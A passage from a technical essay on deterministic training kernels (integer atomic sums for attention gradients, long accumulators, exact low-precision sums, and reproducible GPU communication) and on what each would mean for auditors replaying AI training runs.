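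Using 32-bit integers adds no memory traffic because they take the same space as 32-bit floating-point totals. With 64-bit integers, the traffic from additions to dQ would grow from 8.6 GB to 17 GB for one sequence of 8,192 tokens and 32 heads. Achanta uses 64-bit integers only for dK and sometimes dV, and only when several thread blocks contribute to the same tile. Those gradients need a larger range because the attention weights in a column can sum to as much as the number of queries, whereas each row sums to 1. This adds little traffic because each block adds its dK and dV totals only once.

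### Speed and accuracy of the integer kernel

Using integers slows Achanta's kernel by 1 percent, but processing tiles in any order speeds it up by more. Thread blocks take their next tile from a shared list that starts with the slowest tiles, and without this list the kernel is 3.9 percent slower. Reversing the list left every bit of the gradients unchanged.

Achanta also timed the DASH schedules on the same H100. The table gives average running times relative to FlashAttention-3's normal mode, calculated from the published ratios.

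| Tests | FlashAttention-3, deterministic | DASH | Achanta's kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 shapes taken from real models | 21% longer | 23% longer | 7% shorter |
| 24 shapes, separate keys and values for each query head | 19% longer | 13% longer | 1% longer |
| 24 shapes, eight query heads per key-value head | 25% longer | 21% longer | 6% shorter |

With better schedules, the overhead on this GPU therefore still averages 13 to 23 percent, above the 5 percent target. The integer kernel's three averages are all within the target.

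It has not been ported to Blackwell, where a fixed order still adds substantial overhead. *FLAMIA* (2026), a paper on low-precision attention for Blackwell GPUs, reports that a fixed order for dQ adds 5 to 12 percent overhead when every query head has its own keys and values, and 20 to 34 percent when query heads share them.

The main doubt about integers is whether they represent small gradients accurately. Achanta compared the integer kernel with FlashAttention-3 on data captured while training a language model with about 1 billion parameters. Their overall errors were nearly identical. But in the last layer, at the end of the run, 2.2 percent of the entries of dQ were at least a million times smaller than the largest. The integer kernel's median error on these was 46 percent of the entry's value, compared with about 0.5 percent for FlashAttention-3. In the other layers and steps Achanta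 examined, both kernels had large errors on entries this small.

Such entries hardly affect dQ as a whole. They could still matter with an optimiser like Adam, which adjusts each weight's update to the typical size of its gradient, so a column of dQ that is always tiny can produce normal-sized updates. Achanta found no sign of harm in three training runs of 2,000 steps, which ended with identical weights and a validation loss of 3.946, within the range of 3.939 to 3.951 for the other kernels. Each run covered only about 33 million tokens, too few to rule out a slow effect over a full training run.

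### Long accumulators and slices

Numerical analysts have developed methods that need no bound on the data. The most thorough is the long accumulator, an integer wide enough to hold every number the format can represent. Single-precision numbers range from 2⁻¹⁴⁹ to 2¹²⁸, so 277 bits, plus some room for carries, can hold any sum of them exactly. The program rounds once at the end, and the result doesn't depend on the order of addition, the number of threads or the hardware.

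The disadvantage of the accumulator is its size. A program usually stores it as a row of 32-bit digits, each in a 64-bit integer with space for carries. Nine digits take 72 bytes, compared with 4 for an ordinary total. In the 8,192-token example, the dQ totals would grow from 134 MB to 2.4 GB, and the heads in progress would no longer fit in the L2 cache. Each contribution can span two digits, so a thread block would have to add two 8-byte integers per entry instead of one 4-byte number.

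*det-train* (phanerozoic, 2026) provides a GPU kernel of this type for matrix multiplication. The kernel computes every product exactly in double precision, splits it into 32-bit digits and adds the digits to the accumulator for the corresponding output entry. In tests on two GPU models, the L4 and the RTX PRO 6000, splitting the sums into 2, 4, 8 or 16 parts never changed any bit of the result. Splitting a matrix multiplication across four GPUs also gave the same result as a single process.

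det-train does not include a fused attention kernel, so using it for dQ would mean storing the whole table dS. It also runs on the GPU's double-precision units, not its tensor cores. On an H100, those units do about 34 trillion operations per second, against 989 trillion for 16-bit tensor-core arithmetic, so the multiplications alone would take at least 29 times as long. The documentation promises throughput figures but contains none. It recommends the kernel for work such as debugging and audits, "where the property is worth the throughput".

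A cheaper method cuts each number into slices. *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013) explains that if the slices are narrow enough, the sum of all the first slices is exact and so doesn't depend on order. The same is true of the second slices, and the program adds the slice totals in a fixed order at the end. In the three-number example, the first slice could hold multiples of 0.1 and the second multiples of 0.001:

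```
first slices:    8.0 + 0.0 + 0.0        =  8.0
second slices:   0.000 + 0.004 + 0.004  =  0.008
total:           8.0 + 0.008            =  8.008
```

James Demmel and Hong Diep Nguyen developed fast versions of this idea, including binned summation, which assigns the slices to fixed ranges of exponents and keeps only the highest few. The result is reproducible but not exact, because the program drops anything below the lowest slice it keeps. *Reproducible Floating-Point Aggregation in RDBMSs* (2018), which applies the method to databases, reports that two slices are about as accurate as ordinary summation and that more slices are much more accurate. With one slice, the error can be surprisingly large, because the slice's position may not suit the data. Achanta's method in effect uses a single slice, but it uses the bound B to position that slice to suit the data.

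Using two slices in attention would require four numbers for every entry of dQ instead of one, because each slice needs a running sum and a carry counter. A thread block would also have to update these numbers together, which a single atomic addition can't do.

*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares the reported running times of these methods. It lists an estimate of 1.2 to 1.6 times the normal running time for ReproBLAS, a library that uses binned summation, and up to 16 times for matrix multiplication with ExBLAS, a library that uses long accumulators. It also cites a 2017 proposal by Lutz and Hinds for hardware that supports wide accumulators. To help with dQ, such hardware would have to work on totals shared by all the SMs, whereas Achanta's kernel needs only the integer atomic additions that GPUs already have.

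### Exact sums with 4-bit numbers

CertiSum avoids most of the overhead by training in MXFP4, a format in which each number has 4 bits and every 32 numbers share a power-of-two scale. Products of these numbers are whole multiples of a common unit. If their absolute values add up to less than 2²⁴ units, every partial sum fits in single precision without rounding, so the tensor cores' ordinary result is exact regardless of the order of addition.

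The program checks this condition with quick upper bounds and recomputes any result that fails. In a test on web text, 99.2 percent of the matrix-product outputs needed no more than 24 bits. For attention, CertiSum skips the check and uses exact kernels from the start. The program also leaves partial sums unrounded until it has combined them. Rhyner and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 and −2²⁴, which sum to 1, but to 0 if the program first rounds each to single precision.

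They trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 200 steps and got identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. Changing the number of GPUs partway through didn't change the weights either. For the larger inputs they tested, a training step took 11.8 to 60.5 percent longer than the same MXFP4 training without exact sums, though it was up to 1.24 times as fast as ordinary bfloat16 training. They don't report the overhead of the attention backward pass separately. For a company that already trains in 4 bits, the step overhead is far above the level considered acceptable in the target. But the method does much more than the target asks for, because it covers the whole step and works across manufacturers.

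### Fixed trees and algebraic reformulation

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest two designs for meeting the target, one of which is a fixed reduction tree within a warp. Each of the warp's 32 threads holds a number. The threads add these numbers in 16 pairs, then add the results in 8 pairs, and reach the total after five rounds. The order of addition never varies, but the tree covers only one thread block, and the contributions to dQ come from many blocks.

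A tree could extend across thread blocks, with blocks 1 and 2 forming one pair, blocks 3 and 4 another, and so on. Since a + b equals b + a, whichever block of a pair finishes second could do the addition, so neither would have to wait. But the first would have to write its contribution to memory for the second to read. With 64 KV tiles, each dQ tile needs 63 of these transfers, which move about 17 GB in the 8,192-token example, as much as separate buffers do. Some of this traffic could stay in the L2 cache if paired blocks ran at about the same time. FlashAttention-4's paired blocks avoid this traffic at the lowest level of the tree by exchanging data directly between SMs.

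The researchers' other suggestion is an algebraic reformulation, but they don't say what kind. Achanta's kernel fits the description because it rewrites the sum in a form that doesn't depend on order. Only this suggestion, of the two, is supported by measurements.

### What a zero-knowledge checker would gain

With integer sums, the training specification would no longer have to state the order in which thread blocks add to dQ. The checker would still need the order of additions inside each tile. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) lists what determines the bits of an attention kernel's output, including the width of the key blocks, the masking rule and the format the kernel rounds the weights to. Similar details affect the backward pass.

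Integer addition would hardly shrink the proof. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens under a full mask, one entry of dQ takes 8,192 multiplications and additions, or about 740,000 constraints at the researchers' estimate of 90 each. Replacing the 64 floating-point additions between tiles with integer ones would remove less than 1 percent of those constraints. The checker would also have to confirm the unit, which depends on maxima over whole tensors. A random sample isn't enough to establish a maximum, so either the proof would have to cover every entry, or the checker would have to accept the trainer's unit and check only that the sampled entries stay within the bound.

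Exact matrix products would help much more, because without rounding differences the protocol could use Freivalds' algorithm instead of sampling entries. For the query projection of one Llama 3.1 405B layer on 2,048 tokens, sampling 4,605 entries takes about 6.8 billion constraints, while Freivalds' algorithm needs about 336 million multiplications. At roughly one constraint per multiplication, the algorithm would need a twentieth as many constraints, not counting those for hashing the inputs and checking the final rounding. It would also be very likely to catch even a single wrong entry.

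Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see three obstacles to converting today's bfloat16 products to exact integers:

- The integers are too large for the proof system's 31-bit arithmetic, and splitting them up makes each operation about 121 times as expensive. The multiplications would then take about 41 billion constraints, six times as many as sampling.
- The proof must also check how the GPU rounded each output.
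- Nobody has worked out how to connect the exact product to the chain of roundings inside the GPU.

If the GPU itself added exactly, as in CertiSum, the third obstacle would disappear and the second would shrink to one known rounding rule per output. With 4-bit inputs, most of the integers would also fit in 31 bits. Neither group has tested this combination.

Achanta's kernel lacks the same advantage, because the tensor cores round each tile's contribution before the kernel converts it to an integer. Even with exact products, attention would be harder to check than a multiplication by a weight matrix. Freivalds' algorithm needs the whole table dS, which a fused kernel never stores. The trainer could store dS during a replay, but the proof would still have to cover the exponentials and roundings that produced it.

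## Deterministic training in practice and the rest of the training step

Deterministic attention gradients help an auditor only if the rest of the training step is also reproducible. In the Llama 7B test by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, making the rest of the step deterministic took little extra time. But that test used a dense model on a single server, and larger runs have more places where the order of additions can vary.

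### Matrix products and the choice of kernel

A matrix product normally gives exactly the same result on every run because a single SM computes each tile of the result, but this leaves SMs idle when the result is small and the sums are long. For example, the gradient of a 4,096 × 128 weight matrix has only 32 tiles of 128 × 128, so 100 of an H100's 132 SMs would sit idle while the other 32 summed contributions from every token in the batch.

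A split-K kernel avoids this by dividing the summed dimension (usually called K in matrix libraries) into, say, four parts, so that 128 SMs can work at once. The result is bitwise identical on every run if the SMs write their subtotals to separate buffers instead of adding them atomically. Buffers add much less overhead here than for dQ, because each SM writes its subtotal only once. The four buffers together take 8 MB and fit in the L2 cache.

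*DeepSeek-V4* points out that split-K can't guarantee batch invariance and that cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard matrix library, doesn't provide it. An auditor who replays a step with its original batch doesn't need batch invariance, as long as the software splits the sum the same way both times. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues ensured this by making cuBLAS use the same algorithm each time, which accounts for the 0.8 percentage points that matrix products added to their step.

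Fixing the choice of kernel matters because much training software picks kernels automatically. An autotuner times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. When two versions are almost equally fast, measurement noise determines which one it keeps, and the two may add numbers in different orders.

In 2025, autotuning could make gradients differ between runs in FlexAttention, PyTorch's tool for custom masks. Its backward kernel doesn't use atomic additions for dQ, and the usual advice was that fixed input sizes and the compiler's default mode were enough for repeatable gradients. When a developer tested this with a setting that makes the autotuner choose at random, dQ and dK differed between runs, but dV did not.

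The backward pass computes dQ and dK from dS, which depends on D, a number that a separate small kernel computes in advance for each query. dV does not depend on D. The main attention kernel was the same in every run, but the autotuner had picked different versions of the small kernel, and their sums rounded differently. Forcing a single version, together with a related bug fix, made all three gradients match. PyTorch's compiler has a deterministic setting that prevents the problem.

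Repeating the backward pass within one process probably wouldn't have revealed it, because the autotuner selects a kernel when the program is compiled. A replay weeks later could tune again, perhaps while another job was slowing the GPU, and select a different kernel. The trainer can avoid this without losing speed by tuning once before training, saving the choices and including them in the specification.

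### Embeddings and experts

The embedding table holds one row for each token in the vocabulary. In the backward pass, every occurrence of a token adds to the gradient of the same row, so a common token can receive thousands of contributions in one batch. As with dQ, a kernel that adds them atomically gives results that vary between runs, but sorting the occurrences first fixes the order of addition.

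Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to rounding. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a single different bit in the router's input can change which one processes the token, which changes the result by much more than its last bit. Exact ties are also possible because bfloat16 scores have few digits. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose breaking ties by a fixed rule, such as expert number, and computing a Merkle root of the routing decisions at every step.

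The order of addition may also vary in the backward pass of an expert layer. An expert's weight gradient is a sum over all the tokens it received, which may come from many GPUs. Sending tokens involves no addition, and the researchers found this exchange deterministic at every size they tested. But if each GPU writes its tokens into the next free slot on the receiving GPU, the tokens' positions depend on which message arrives first, and the order of the sum may too.

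A kernel can prevent this by assigning the slots in advance. If GPU 1 has three tokens for an expert and GPU 2 has two, GPU 1 gets slots 1 to 3 and GPU 2 gets slots 4 and 5, regardless of which finishes sending first. The GPUs have to exchange these counts first, but they are tiny compared with the tokens. Each token's own gradient is a sum of contributions from all the experts that processed the token, and these must also be added in a fixed order.

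### Communication between GPUs

In fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU computes gradients from its own share of the batch. An operation called reduce-scatter then adds the gradients from all the GPUs and leaves each GPU with the totals for its part of the weights. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, can use a feature called NVLS to do the addition in the switch that connects the GPUs. With NVLS, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues got identical bits at nearly full bandwidth, so determinism added almost no time.

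Tensor parallelism, which splits each layer among the GPUs of a server, is harder to make deterministic. Each GPU computes part of every sum in the layer's output, and an all-reduce adds the parts and gives every GPU the total. On H100s, this operation was not deterministic under NVLS for messages above 128 MB. Two other NCCL settings fixed the order of addition but reduced bandwidth by 64 and 89 percent.

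The researchers make two different guesses about the effect of the faster setting on a whole training step. One is an increase of 6 to 10 percent, and the other is that the effect is "likely small in practice" because GPUs can compute while they communicate. A rough estimate for Llama 3.1 405B suggests how the two fit together. A sequence of 8,192 tokens gives messages of 268 MB, and a typical implementation needs four all-reduces per layer, or 504 in total. The researchers' example puts the deterministic bandwidth at 169 GB/s, which implies a normal rate of about 469 GB/s:

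```
normal:          268 MB / 469 GB/s = 0.6 ms
deterministic:   268 MB / 169 GB/s = 1.6 ms
extra:           504 × 1.0 ms      ≈ 0.5 s
```

Eight GPUs at 40 percent of their peak speed need about 6.3 seconds to process the sequence, so the extra time adds 8 percent if none of it overlaps with computation and close to zero if all of it does. Complete overlap is difficult because the next operation in the layer usually needs the result of the all-reduce, so the GPU must have independent work to do in the meantime.

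The 8 percent may be too low. An H100 can send data to its neighbours at no more than 450 GB/s, so a normal rate of 469 GB/s is probably NCCL's "bus bandwidth". For eight GPUs, this is 1.75 times the message size divided by the transfer time. Correcting for this raises the estimate to 14 percent. The overhead of tensor parallelism could therefore be larger than the total overhead the researchers measured on Llama 7B, including attention.

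Splitting large messages may keep NVLS deterministic and preserve most of its speed. For a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, a message reaches 128 MB, the size at which NVLS stopped being deterministic, at about 4,000 tokens. The researchers' example of a slow all-reduce uses 100 MB, which is below that size. If the limit applies to each message separately, the trainer could send 8,192 tokens as four messages of 67 MB each.

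Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing a custom all-reduce instead. A general library has to handle any number of GPUs and any message size, but tensor parallelism usually involves the same eight GPUs and the same sizes at every step. The kernel could therefore have a fixed addition tree built in. For example, each GPU could be responsible for one eighth of the entries. The others would write their contributions into separate slots in its memory, and it would add them in this order before sending back the total:

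```
((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + ((5 + 6) + (7 + 8))
```

The researchers expect such a kernel to match NCCL's normal bandwidth. PyTorch lets each form of parallelism use its own communication software, so the trainer could replace only this operation.

Thinking Machines Lab's post *Interaction Models* provides evidence that this is realistic. The company wrote its own all-reduce and reduce-scatter kernels, which use NVLS and are deterministic on Blackwell GPUs. They also give bitwise identical results under tensor parallelism and a related way of splitting the work. Their latency was so low that, for a time, the company's training system ran faster with its reproducible kernels than without them.

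All-reduce between two servers was deterministic in a test with NCCL's default settings and messages from 32 to 1,024 MB. But if each server contributed one number to every sum, the result couldn't have varied, because a + b always equals b + a. A test with three or more servers would be more informative.

For a zero-knowledge proof, the specification also has to state the order of additions in every all-reduce and reduce-scatter. When the switch does the additions, the checker needs the switch's addition order and rounding rules. The specification doesn't need these details for operations that only move data.

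### DeepSeek and ByteDance

Some companies already make large parts of their training deterministic for their own reasons. DeepSeek reports that its kernels for DeepSeek-V4 are deterministic and batch-invariant from end to end. It wants bitwise identical results across pre-training, post-training and inference, and finds that this helps it trace hardware and software faults. DeepSeek-V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, so the claim must cover the backward pass of its expert layers as well as its attention kernel, which uses separate buffers.

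That makes DeepSeek-V4 the best evidence that determinism is practical for a large model of the kind the June protocol doesn't yet cover. It is weak evidence about speed, because DeepSeek says only that the overhead is minimal.

The work on DASH at ByteDance drew on experience of training with thousands of GPUs. The company also uses exact repetition to find bugs. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run on a thousand GPUs that set off an alert after more than 3,000 steps. Engineers spent five days swapping kernels and changing settings without finding the cause, which was a bug in the backward pass of the embedding table that corrupted a few rows when certain rare token patterns occurred.

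The losses of the faulty run and a correct run were identical at step 3,080. The first sign of the fault came at step 3,081, when the losses differed by 0.00001, on a loss of more than 4. Unless the engineers had restarted both runs from a shared checkpoint shortly before, thousands of steps on a thousand GPUs must have repeated exactly or almost exactly.

OpGuard automates this kind of comparison. It identifies equivalent operations in different training programs, such as an attention block or a normalisation, and computes a short fingerprint of the numbers at each one. It then compares the fingerprints from two runs and reports the first that differs. Fingerprints take far less storage than the numbers themselves. Comparing them also avoids the need to choose a tolerance, which is hard because a difference of 10⁻⁴ may be harmless in one tensor and the sign of a serious bug in another.

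In eight months of use at ByteDance, OpGuard helped diagnose 20 bugs, 11 of which earlier attempts had failed to diagnose. One was a single-bit error in the routing of tokens to experts. In a separate monitoring mode, OpGuard detected more than 21 cases of hardware silently corrupting data.

Even so, Zhou and colleagues call determinism across the whole training system "too costly, if not infeasible" in production. They fix easily controlled sources of variation, such as random seeds, data order and choice of kernels, and treat any that remain as possible bugs. Their view seems to conflict with DeepSeek's report, but DeepSeek wrote kernels for one family of models, while ByteDance has to support several training frameworks and kinds of hardware.

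### The 5 percent figure from Thinking Machines

In *Interaction Models*, Thinking Machines reports "batch-invariant kernels with minimal (<5%) e2e performance overhead" ("e2e" means end to end). The 5 percent figure is an upper limit and does not measure the overhead of a deterministic attention backward pass, though people who think determinism already adds little overhead often cite it.

In reinforcement learning, the kernels make the sampler, which uses the model to generate text, agree with the trainer, which processes the same text to update the weights. If the two programs round differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* explains that reinforcement learning can amplify these differences until training becomes unstable, and demonstrates exact agreement on a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

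The attention kernel that Thinking Machines Lab describes addresses a mismatch in the forward pass. Standard kernels divide the keys differently when a sampler processes a whole prompt at once than when it then generates one token at a time. The company's kernel always divides them into the same blocks, for example 4,096 tokens counted from the start, so that the additions happen in the same order in both cases.

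The post doesn't mention the order of additions to dQ, and batch invariance is a different property from run-to-run determinism. It also doesn't give a baseline or specify whether the overhead applies to training, generation or both. The 5 percent figure therefore doesn't show that anyone has met the June target, which is also 5 percent.

Reported figures suggest that the overhead of reproducible kernels can fall quickly. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the batch-invariant kernels that Thinking Machines released in 2025 had an overhead of about 61.5 percent when generating text, and SGLang's developers later reduced it to about 34 percent. These figures come from different systems, so they don't form a single trend.

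### Developers and auditors

Most of this work serves developers who want to reproduce their own runs. An auditor's requirements differ in several ways because the trainer might be lying.

A developer can turn on determinism only when needed. OpGuard works even if the faulty run was not deterministic, because engineers need only a reference run that should have given the same numbers. An auditor, however, chooses after training which steps to check, so the trainer has to run every step deterministically and bear the overhead throughout.

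Developers can also dismiss a mismatch between two runs once they confirm that, for example, a newer library in one of them caused it. An auditor can't simply accept that explanation, since a dishonest trainer would offer the same one. The specification therefore has to include the software, settings and kernel choices before training begins.

A developer's fingerprint only has to detect accidental changes in the numbers, but an auditor needs a cryptographic hash because the trainer may try to deceive the auditor. A developer can also use a closed-source kernel without knowing its order of addition, while a zero-knowledge checker needs to know that order.

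Companies therefore have their own reasons to develop most of the deterministic kernels an auditor would need. They do not have such reasons to run the kernels at all times, publish how the kernels add numbers, or freeze their software for an outsider.

### The dispute over present cost

In online discussions in 2026 among people interested in AI verification, one participant suggested treating the overhead of deterministic computation as an open question for any scheme based on replaying computations. Another replied that the overhead is already low, because DeepSeek and Thinking Machines use deterministic software in production and report that its overhead is "minimal" and 5 percent, respectively. A further reply called these signs promising but said that overhead might be higher at other companies or in future systems.

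The two reports are weaker evidence than the reply suggests, because one gives no number and the other measures something else. The Llama 7B test is better evidence of low overhead. Its step overhead was 1.6 to 8.2 percent, but it didn't include tensor parallelism or expert layers.

One critic argued that exact replay is far harder than its supporters assume. Every part of the system has to be reproducible, including the compiler, the communication library and the data pipeline, and a single exception breaks the replay. Some operations have no deterministic version, some vendors don't publish their code, and any software update can change the resulting bits. The critic added that honest companies would face these difficulties too, which would give them a reason to move their work to unmonitored hardware.

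A defender replied that common programs for running trained models already give identical results under fixed conditions, and that the only true variation in tests came from atomic operations. Companies also have an incentive to remove this variation because it makes reinforcement learning less stable. The critic accepted this for running models but not for training them.

The critic is right about the engineering work that deterministic training requires. The FlexAttention case shows that a kernel's output can vary even when its main computation doesn't, and a company would have to check for such problems again after every update. But this work mostly takes engineers' time, and we can infer little from it about how much slower training would be.

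The critic also argued that an auditor would need a lot of compute to check even a sample of training steps, because each step depends on the state left by the one before. This is less of a problem in the June protocol, which has the trainer store the weights from every step.

The critic also objected that a cheater could hide small changes among false alarms until the auditor learned to ignore them. This is a serious problem for checks that allow some variation, and a reason to want exact determinism. If honest replays match bit for bit, the auditor can detect a tiny change as easily as a large one, and faulty hardware is one of the few innocent explanations for a mismatch.
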